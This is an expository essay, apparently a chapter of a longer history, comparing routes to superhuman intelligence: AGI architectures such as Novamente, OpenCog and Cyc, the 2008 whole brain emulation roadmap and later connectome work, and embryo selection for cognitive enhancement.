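In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to reach superintelligence quickly, before nanotechnology could do its damage. By 2006 he was more concerned that people would build a powerful AI in the mistaken belief that it would be friendly. He looked for a way for a program to rewrite itself and still keep its goals, perhaps by proving each change correct, as engineers do with computer chip designs. He wanted this mathematical problem solved before anyone started a self-improving program.

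*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), gave the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and listed its activities as research, education and conferences. By 2013 the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that year it published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how suddenly such an explosion might come. The 2002 theory never had the practical test Yudkowsky had planned.

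## Novamente, OpenCog, Cyc and other AGI architecture projects

Yudkowsky wanted a theory of the mind before anyone wrote a seed AI. Ben Goertzel, who helped run the AGI-09 poll, also thought that general intelligence needed many specialised parts, but he started programming them in the 1990s. His design has been called Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog and, since the latest rewrite, OpenCog Hyperon.

This kind of AGI architecture is a plan for a whole mind. Its designers decide which faculties the mind needs and how they fit together, then program each one and let the system learn within that structure. These projects tested the integrated designs that most AGI-09 respondents favoured.

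### How Novamente was meant to think

Goertzel's *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* describes Novamente as a store of knowledge with several processes acting on it. The store is a network of nodes and links, both called Atoms. A node can represent an object in view, an action or a general concept, and most nodes have no English name. Each Atom has a truth value, made up of a probability and the weight of evidence behind it. It also has an attention value, which estimates how important the Atom is now and in the long term.

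One process is logical inference with probabilities. In a simple case, it combines two links, from A to B and from B to C, into a new link from A to C:

P(C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given B) + P(not B given A) × P(C given not B)

Suppose 80% of the round objects in a virtual room are balls, and fetching a ball earns praise 90% of the time and fetching anything else 15% of the time. If roundness makes no further difference, fetching a round object earns praise with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75.

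Inference of this kind can establish that fetching the ball is a good idea, but the system also needs a procedure for fetching it. Novamente had MOSES for this, an evolutionary search that scores many small programs on a task, uses statistics to find what the better ones have in common, and generates new candidates based on those features. Another process looked for combinations of Atoms that occurred surprisingly often and could serve as new concepts.

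All these processes have far too many possibilities to search. In a store of a million Atoms, for example, inference could try to combine about 500 billion pairs. Novamente therefore ran a simulated economy, with one currency for short-term importance and another for long-term importance, to direct computing time toward the Atoms that seemed most useful.

Goertzel's main claim was that these parts would help one another, which he later called cognitive synergy. When one process got stuck, the system would translate the problem into a form that another could handle. For example, if inference failed to produce a way to reach a ball behind a wall, program search might find one, and inference could rule out programs that conflicted with known facts before the search tested them. He concluded that the parts had to be designed in detail to work together. He thought that connecting the best components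 built by separate teams was unlikely to work.

### What Goertzel's teams promised and built

Goertzel's company Webmind Inc. worked on the first version from 1997 to 2000 and wrote much of the code. Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, called it a "true digital mind in the making". He led his next company, Novamente LLC, from 2001 to 2011, with a team that included 15 programmers and scientists, according to *Goertzel CV May 2021*.

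By about 2006, an incomplete version of Novamente was controlling a humanoid figure in a simulated world. Its teachers had taught it to play fetch and tag, find objects and recognise them by name. It could not yet manage an Easter egg hunt that involved learning from other players. The long-term goal was an artificial scientist that would take in text and data from the internet and make discoveries alongside human scientists. Goertzel thought this was closer than it looked, because he conjectured that science needs no mental mechanisms beyond those for hunting eggs in a robust, adaptive and socially aware way. The company also made software for virtual pets, which it planned to launch in an online children's game in April 2010.

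In 2008 the team released much of the code as OpenCog so volunteers could contribute. OpenCog's public roadmap later gave 2019 to 2021 as the date for "Full-On Human Level AGI". *From here to AGI* (Goertzel and Yu, 2014), however, described complex AGI architectures as only partly implemented and inadequately tested. Goertzel's *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book, put human-level AGI one to two decades away, between 2025 and 2035.

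OpenCog missed the roadmap's date, and around 2020 its developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) explains that the old system was hard to use and scale. Two developers had connected it to a deep learning library, but OpenCog ran much more slowly than the neural networks, especially when those used graphics processors. Hyperon keeps the network of Atoms and adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are also stored as Atoms. A program can therefore inspect and rewrite other programs, or itself, much as Yudkowsky had wanted for Aicore.

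In 2023 the team tested a prototype of Hyperon's distributed store with 300 million Atoms on five servers. The first alpha version of the framework came out at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2025. The ASI Alliance, a group of organisations that includes Goertzel's SingularityNET, announced that the store and the language were now extremely fast, though mainly on sparse tasks, and Goertzel said that work remained. MEXC reports pilots that year in games, bioinformatics, mathematics and robotics. After nearly three decades, the project offered developers tools for experiments but had not yet shown that a complete version of the design could think.

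### Cyc and hand-entered common sense

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, the program Yudkowsky admired, would make promising discoveries and then stall. Lenat decided that such programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc to supply it. His staff wrote facts and rules in a logical language, one at a time. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by itself once it had enough of this knowledge. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) recounts that he expected it to then read ordinary text and carry out scientific experiments.

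In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. Liu's *Cyc* puts the project's total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour matched Lenat's higher estimate and produced at least 60 times as many rules as he had thought necessary, but Cyc never reached the stage at which it would learn mostly by itself.

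Cyc had some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a case in which Cyc flagged possible insider trading. The system had data from an organisational chart showing that two people had once sat next to each other, and a rule that people who sit together know each other. But for each new customer, the company's staff still had to interview experts and enter their knowledge.

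Liu concludes that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, and adds that the company's secrecy made this worse. The secrecy also makes Liu's conclusion slightly less certain, because outsiders could not test the system properly. But a company with a machine that could learn from any book would have had strong commercial reasons to show it.

Lenat had good reason to enter the knowledge by hand, because facts this obvious rarely appear in textbooks or encyclopedias, and he did not think a machine could get them by reading. Text does contain them indirectly, though. Few writers say that people eat only when awake, but in many stories the characters wake up before they have breakfast. A network trained to predict the next word predicts better if it learns such regularities, even if nobody states them. The amount of text also matters. At ten tokens per rule, all of Cyc would come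 to about 300 million tokens, a thousandth of the text used to train GPT-3. This comparison is slightly unfair to Cyc, because a rule stated in logic can support exact deductions that a sentence cannot.

### Smaller projects and a changing field

Other designers each worked from a single principle. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer maker Palm, based his company Numenta on the idea that the outer layer of the brain uses much the same learning method everywhere. Numenta's software, hierarchical temporal memory, imitates how that layer might learn sequences. The entrepreneur Peter Voss wanted a system that would learn new concepts immediately, from conversation and a few examples, and his company sold conversational assistants to businesses. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who also worked on Novamente, built NARS, a reasoning system designed to work with too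 little knowledge and time. It uses one logic for everything and can revise any belief.

Voss's company and Numenta were private businesses, while NARS was a university project with modest resources. All three were active in 2020, and Goertzel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that NARS was "still moving forward impressively". None has produced a system with a range of abilities close to that of a large language model.

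The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has counted the projects that were trying to build AGI. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, was the first attempt, and it found 45. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72, but most of the increase came from better searching. With the newer methods, the 2017 figure rises to 70. The field had hardly grown, but it was moving out of universities:

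| Where projects were based | 2017 (recounted) | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 32 | 39 |
| Universities | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofits | 6 | 6 |
| Listed companies | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 4 | 7 |

A few projects appear in two rows. The decline in universities happened mainly because project leaders left, often for other work in AI. A project counted as "active" if it had shown any visible activity within three years, even if it had made no progress.

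The survey left out deep learning projects unless they explicitly aimed at AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues explained that there was too much deep learning work to survey and that it would have dominated the results. The survey came out in 2020, the same year as GPT-3, and it omitted most of the people working on the method that has come closest to AGI. Deep learning was still represented among the four largest projects, which were DeepMind, OpenAI and two European efforts to simulate the brain. The largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest.

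### DeepMind, from the same circle

DeepMind's founders had ties to designers of AGI architectures and to early writers on AI risk. Co-founder Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, first presented the company in public at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. According to the article *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, mainly to get a minute with the investor Peter Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded work on AI risk, invested later. In an exchange under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said he had joined the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

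Hassabis told the summit that AI researchers should study the brain's software rather than its hardware. For example, he said, the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them. DeepMind put this idea into a neural network rather than another hand-built architecture. Its Atari system trained on stored moments from its earlier play. It learned to play video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, so engineers did not have to program in concepts such as a ball or a wall.

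DeepMind showed its first Atari results in December 2013, and Google bought the company a month later. DeepMind's researchers went on to train the Gopher and Chinchilla language models. The company's founders had the same goal as Goertzel and drew on some of the same ideas about the mind, so comparing the two projects is informative, though DeepMind also had much more money after the sale.

### Why the architectures fell behind

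Lack of money may partly explain why Novamente did not take off. Fifteen people are few for building a complete mind, and Goertzel already suspected in the early 1990s that his programs were too small. But Cyc had a large budget for decades and did not take off either. The results of more funding were also harder to predict for Novamente than for language models. Developers of language models can predict roughly how much ten times the compute will lower the loss, and can first show investors the gains from smaller models. More programmers would have helped Goertzel finish more components, but nobody could say how much more intelligent the whole system would be.

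A deeper problem was that the architectures had no overall objective that training could steadily improve. MOSES could improve a program for fetching a ball because the task gave it a score, but the team had no comparable score for whether Novamente as a whole was getting closer to general intelligence. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that Goertzel co-wrote, treated finding suitable tasks for measuring AGI as a challenge in its own right. Even with a good score, Novamente's simulated economy could assign credit for a success to particular Atoms only roughly, far less precisely than backpropagation assigns credit.

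It is harder to say whether the components failed to combine, because nobody finished the system that was supposed to combine them. In Goertzel's view, the benefits depended on a whole set of parts working together, so a disappointing partial version did not refute the design. The team also learned little from such a version about what to fix. He acknowledged that many details of the design had to be defined and tested during programming, which slowed the work. An approach that shows its main benefits only at the end is risky even if it is correct. Language models, by contrast, were useful for something at every size, so their developers could correct mistakes along the way.

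Hardware widened the gap. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do very fast. Following links through a network of Atoms means jumping around in memory, which those processors do poorly. Goertzel's partners were designing a chip for this, but the work was at an early stage in 2023.

Of these explanations, the lack of a trainable objective is the strongest. It applies to both Cyc and Novamente, despite their very different budgets, and helps explain why funding went elsewhere. However, a trainable objective would not have been enough without suitable chips. The synergy claim remains largely untested.

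### Do language models need the architects' parts?

The architects reply that language models succeeded at something narrower than general intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues argued in 2023 that these models go only slightly beyond their training data, and seem general because the data covers so much of what people care about. They thought the models were especially weak at original creative work and at long chains of reasoning, such as those needed to prove important new theorems. They did not expect human-level AGI from language models or from any system centred on them. In their preferred design, a language model would be one module under the control of explicit knowledge and reasoning.

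Results reported in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the part of this argument about reasoning, which held that such models hardly go beyond what they have seen. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. By OpenAI's account, an unreleased model found the proof, and the company's public model GPT-6 Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Astra, with the standard program around it, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions and has to work out the goal.

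The same test supports the architects' view that memory matters. Astra scored 99.9% with a different connecting program that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Better memory made a very large difference, as Goertzel would have expected, but this memory consisted of the model's own earlier reasoning, with no weighted symbols or separate inference engine.

Search engines, ordinary programs and proof checkers give the agents of 2026 several faculties that the architects wanted. Separate teams built most of these tools for other purposes, and Goertzel thought a system assembled from such parts was unlikely to work. It works because the tools accept and return text, which the language model has learned to use for almost anything. Text now serves much of the purpose that he gave to the shared store of Atoms.

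Language models still lack some of what the architectures were meant to provide. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, so an agent keeps most new knowledge in notes outside the network. Hyperon is designed to revise its beliefs continually and record how much evidence supports each one. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the tests of practical work that the AGI Society lists. Better memory or reasoning modules might close such gaps, but so might more training, which has closed many others.

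Goertzel's project has moved toward language models. Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw* summarises a 2026 plan for HyperClaw, a system that uses Hyperon to coordinate other AI programs. Its first version manages several language models in research tasks such as financial analysis. A second version is meant to add Goertzel's probabilistic inference and evolutionary program search over a shared store. If the second version clearly outperforms the first with the same language models and the same amount of computing, that will be the first direct evidence for cognitive synergy.

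## The 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation

Goertzel and Lenat had to decide what a mind needs and how its parts fit together. Whole brain emulation would avoid that problem by copying a brain in which the parts already work. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out what this would take. The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford in May 2007, attended by Hanson and specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology.

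An emulation has to do more than behave like a person. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O its output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs. An emulation must also move from one state to the next as the brain does, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

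### From a preserved brain to a running program

Technicians would start by preserving a brain chemically, staining it with heavy metals to make the cell membranes visible, and cutting it into slices about 50 nanometres thick. Electron microscopes would then photograph the slices at a resolution of 5 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. Imaging a whole human brain this way would produce about 10²¹ image points. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that 1,000 slicing machines, each ten times faster than those of 2008, could slice a whole brain in three and a half years. A thousand microscopes with 1,000 electron beams each could photograph it in just under four years, provided that only a tenth of the tissue needed the finest resolution.

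Software would then turn the images into a model. It would align the slices, follow each fibre from one slice to the next, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals), identify the types of cell and estimate how each one behaves. In 2008 people did most of the tracing by hand and needed one to two hours per cubic micrometre. At that speed, tracing a human brain would take more than 100 billion years of work.

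Finally, a computer would run the model, updating every neuron and synapse many times a second. The emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings, since people deprived of sensation or movement begin to have mental difficulties within days. Sandberg and Bostrom expected simulating the body and surroundings to need far less computing than simulating the brain.

### How much detail, and when computers would be ready

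Nobody knew how finely a model would have to represent the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. These estimates assume scale separation, which means that a summary can replace small-scale details without changing what happens at larger scales. Computers have this property, so a program can copy an old computer's logic without modelling its electric currents. If brains lack it, as turbulent fluids do, emulation may be infeasible.

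| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year for memory | Year for processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ions in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2019 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of about 100 chemicals | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2029 | 2044 or 2087 |

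The years are the earliest in which $1 million was expected to buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain. For processing, the earlier year follows the trend for supercomputers, which improved tenfold every 3.7 years, and the later year follows the trend for ordinary computers, which took 6.4 years to improve as much. Level 5, for example, requires about 10²² operations a second because it has 10¹⁵ compartments, each updated 10,000 times a second at about 1,000 operations per update. The estimates are rough, but a tenfold error would move the dates by only about four to six years.

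However, the supercomputer dates are too early for a $1 million budget. They match an extrapolation from the full power of Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which cost about $100 million. For $1 million, the same trend reaches level 4 around 2026. The factors listed for level 4 also multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second rather than 10¹⁸, which would add almost four years.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough, and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. Sandberg gave a more cautious forecast in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). He generated 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation arrives only when computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Among the scenarios that succeed, the median year is 2064, and only 2.4% succeed before 2040. Computing is the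 last to be ready in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With different data on computer prices, neuroscience is most often last, at 51%. Sandberg acknowledged that the results largely combine his own guesses.

### Why the route appealed, and what Hanson expected

Emulation seemed to need a great deal of engineering but no new theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that a complete record of a brain's parts, and of the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, would be enough to emulate it. If rhythmic activity across the brain turned out to matter for thought, for example, an accurate copy would produce it even if nobody understood why it mattered. Researchers would still need to understand the brain well enough to know which details to record. Emulation also had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success.

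Hanson compared whole brain emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer who doesn't understand the program can write an emulator for the old machine and run the program unchanged. When the roadmap came out, Hanson announced it on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and quoted its remark that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact.

Hanson explored that impact in *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated person. If a company can copy a skilled worker like a file, competition should push wages down to roughly the cost of the computer time needed to run a copy. He expected most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and to think perhaps a thousand times faster than humans. Their economy might double every month or so. Ordinary people would lose their jobs, though those who owned shares or property could live well on the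 returns.

Hanson thought emulations were somewhat more likely than other kinds of human-level AI to arrive first. He had asked AI researchers how far their specialities had come in 20 years, and a typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, whereas he expected emulations within about a century. This comparison relied on AI progress continuing at the same pace and on specialists being able to judge how much progress was still needed.

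### The case that brain research would produce AI first

The main argument against Hanson's order is that a finished emulation requires everything that brain-inspired AI requires, plus a huge amount of data. To turn a scan into a model, researchers must learn how each type of neuron responds to signals and how synapses change with experience. Anyone who knows these rules could use them in an artificial network without copying a particular person's brain. Such a network would need no complete scan, and its designers could leave out whatever is useful only to a living body.

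Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that parts of the emulation effort could help AI, for example if the small circuits of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, turned out to work as a general learning system.

A supporter of Hanson could reply that the cortex may have no such general system. If intelligence depends on thousands of specialised circuits that evolution added one by one, knowing how individual neurons work would not reveal a shortcut, and copying the whole brain might still be easier.

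The critics have been right about the order so far, but mostly for a different reason than the one they gave. The methods that made neural networks succeed at scale did not come from attempts at emulation. Much of the help has instead gone from AI to neuroscience. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes how neural networks now trace neurons through stacks of microscope images, the job that once took hours per cubic micrometre. Sandberg and Bostrom had also allowed for AI speeding up neuroscience in this way.

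### Progress in mapping, recording and modelling

A connectome is a map of all the connections in a brain. The table shows the state of connectome mapping and the largest share of neurons whose activity researchers have recorded at once.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans* | 302 | All, in about ten animals | About 50% |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% |
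| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | A tiny local sample |

Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of the animal, partly because a connectome leaves so much out. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. Researchers could estimate these from recordings of a living animal, but recordings are hard to get. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons), the best recordings cover half the neurons of a worm held still, and less than a third when it crawls, because its head swings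 too fast to follow.

The first complete connectome of an adult fly brain, published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Proofreaders spent 33 person-years on the first version. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The nerve cord carries signals between brain and body, as the spinal cord does in humans.

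The map of mouse cortex published in 2025 covers a cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses that software detected, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At that rate, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, even if their larger neurons were no harder to trace. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse brain. Schons now thinks it possible to map a mouse brain for $100 million in about five years, using tissue that swells for easier imaging, coloured protein labels for individual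 neurons, and better tracing software. That would be about $1.40 per neuron, but nobody has yet shown that these methods work together on a whole mouse brain.

Two large European projects tried to model mammalian brains before such maps existed. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2009 he said that a detailed model of a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed model of a sliver of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. They had no complete map of this tissue, so they used statistical rules to decide which neurons to connect. Markram also launched the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion from the European Union and its partners. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its direction and management in 2014. The project then reorganised around shared data and tools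 for brain research, and it ended in 2023 without a human emulation. The two projects suggest that money and supercomputers could not make up for the missing data.

### The fly that was said to be uploaded

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly brain. Its video showed a simulated fly walking toward food, stopping to clean itself, and eating. The Decoder covered the announcement in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), shows that much of the simulated fly did not come from a measured brain.

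| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Microscope images of a real fly |
| Whether each connection excites or inhibits | Software predictions |
| Electrical properties of neurons | The same assumed values for every neuron |
| Shape of the body | X-ray scan of a real fly |
| Leg movements in walking | Training to imitate real flies |
| Strength of the links between brain and body | Values chosen by hand |
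| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely absent |

The brain part came from a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is

w = W × s × n

where n is the number of synapses in the connectome, s is +1 if the connection excites and −1 if it inhibits, and W is a single constant for the entire brain, which the researchers set by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. This is a real success for the connectome, because the route from taste to feeding came from the wiring. Eon's announcement, reposted as Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, cited 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, but this figure is for the earlier model, which had no body.

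The walking is much weaker evidence. A few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the fly's brain set its direction and speed, while separately trained controllers moved its legs. The simulated eyes sent signals to the brain, but these had little effect on behaviour. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter, for its article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

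In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues then showed how misleading lifelike movement can be. They connected the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They fed signals from the body into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial network to turn the output of its motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated body walked much like a fly, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the added network, so a random set of connections could probably have worked as well as the worm's. A realistic walk is therefore almost no evidence that the brain model is right, though this does not undermine the earlier result on sugar and feeding.

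### How the forecast has fared

The hardware forecast was reasonably good for processing speed. In 2022 Frontier became the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test, three years after the earlier date for level 4, though it cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Sandberg and Bostrom expected speed to be a more serious problem than memory, but for simple neuron models memory has turned out to be the more serious problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with such models needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single modern AI chip can perform, but also one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the chip holds. Moving data between chips is a further limit.

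In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain and had a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a human brain. If the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of synapses, running a model with all the synapses at full speed would take 600 to 1,200 times as much computing power. The team also had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells, so even a faster version would not be an emulation.

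Sandberg and Bostrom identified the right scanning method, electron microscopy of thin slices, which produced nearly all the connectomes that exist. They correctly saw that its resolution was already good enough and that the difficulty lay in scaling up. But they thought a map of the brain detailed enough to show how small groups of cortical neurons connect might be possible in the very near future, and 18 years later the largest finished map of mouse cortex covers a piece about the size of a grain of sand.

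The 2008 roadmap was least accurate about modelling. It identified no obstacle to attempting an emulation of an invertebrate, and predicted that the models would need only ordinary progress in neuroscience. For decades, computers have been fast enough to emulate a worm, but there is still no validated emulation of one. The roadmap did list whether a cell's function can be read from its image among the main uncertainties. That question remains unsolved, and neuroscientists also disagree about which chemicals and non-neuronal cells a model must include. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so the small workforce may partly explain the slow progress.

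The forecast of a human emulation by mid-century could still prove correct, and Schons thinks one is likely within the next few decades. It looks much more certain that AI will come before emulation. Language models already do a wide range of intellectual work, while no emulation can yet reproduce the full behaviour of a worm. Emulation could now reach superintelligence first only if AI progress stopped for a long time, and much recent progress in brain mapping has depended on AI.

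## Embryo selection and other biological enhancement

Biological enhancement would use genetics, drugs or healthier conditions for growth to improve living human brains instead of copying them. The early risk writers Shulman and Bostrom worked out one version in detail in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, usually produces several embryos, and clinics already tested some for serious inherited diseases. Shulman and Bostrom asked what would happen if parents also chose the embryo whose genes predicted the highest intelligence.

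The prediction uses a polygenic score. To calculate it, researchers collect DNA and test results from a very large number of people, estimate how much each common genetic variant raises or lowers the results, and add up those estimates for a new embryo. Like scaled deep learning, the method relies on data instead of an understanding of the underlying mechanism, so it requires no theory of how genes build a brain.

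### What one choice can gain

IQ scores average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose that genetic effects that simply add up account for half of the variance in IQ. Half of that genetic variance lies between families and half among siblings, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. The genetic spread among sibling embryos is then

s = 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5 IQ points

Shulman and Bostrom used this spread in a simulation of 10 million couples, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, describes. A formula gives the same results. The expected gain from implanting the best of n embryos, rather than one at random, is

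G = s × m(n), with m(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here m(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, φ(x) is the distribution's density at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral includes the factor n because any of the n embryos could be the best, and the power n − 1 because the other n − 1 must all fall below it. The integral is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

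These gains assume that the parents know every relevant genetic effect. With an imperfect score, they sometimes choose the wrong embryo. Measured IQ varies among siblings by about 10.6 points, more than the 7.5 due to genes, so even a perfect genetic score would explain only about half of the variance among them. If a real score explains a share R² of it, the gain shrinks to

G = s × m(n) × √(R²/0.5)

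The gain is proportional to the square root of the variance a score explains, so a score that explains a quarter as much variance still gives half the gain. The last two columns of the table below use the accuracy of published scores in 2022 and the accuracy that one company claimed in 2026.

| Embryos to choose from | Perfect score (50%) | Score explaining 19% | Score explaining 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
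| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 | 7.6 |

More embryos help less and less. Doubling the gain from ten embryos would take nearly 600, and an IVF patient typically has about five.

### Breeding several generations in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger gains if biologists learned to grow human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Parents could then choose among hundreds of embryos. A laboratory could also test a set of embryos, take stem cells from the best, use them to grow new eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the process. Ten generations might take a few years. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference article on the procedure, traces its current form to a proposal by Shulman in 2009.

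Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add somewhat less than 65 IQ points, and ten rounds less than 130. Choosing once among a hundred embryos adds only 18.8 points, even if the score used to rank them is perfect. Repeated rounds add more because crossing brings together favourable variants from many embryos, which a single embryo would have to get by luck all at once. Each new generation also varies around a higher average.

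A simple model shows why this might go beyond the human range. Suppose 10,000 variants matter equally and each is as common as its alternative. Everyone has 20,000 copies in total, of which 10,000 are favourable on average, with a standard deviation of about 71. Even a one-in-a-billion person would have only about 10,420 favourable copies, so nearly half of the possible improvements would still be missing.

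The model can't hold for very large gains, since it would allow a gain of 1,500 IQ points. Bostrom put the limit below 300. Neither number means much, because IQ ranks people against other people. Nobody knows whether effects that add up within the normal range would keep adding up far outside it. Bostrom claimed more cautiously that the average person produced this way might equal or somewhat exceed the most intelligent human in history, and that a large, well-organised population of such people might be collectively superintelligent.

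A single person would find it harder to meet the definition of superintelligence. In the discussion beneath *SRG 4*, one participant pointed out that even someone far smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would lack the time and memory to become an expert in every field. Such a person might outdo everyone else in any field they studied, but they could not do so in practically every field.

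### Abler people as a help to the other routes

Shulman and Bostrom thought embryo selection could have significant but probably not drastic effects on society over the following 50 years. They thought large effects were possible over several generations, or with eggs and sperm derived from stem cells. Much would depend on how many parents used it. If one child in 400 was selected from among ten embryos, Bostrom expected the social effect over one generation to be negligible. If one child in ten was, he expected selected children to make up a large fraction of Harvard's undergraduates.

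A small average gain in IQ can have a larger effect at the top of the distribution. If every child gained 7 points and the spread stayed the same, the share above 145 would rise about fourfold. This is why biological enhancement looked useful for research even if it never produced a superintelligence.

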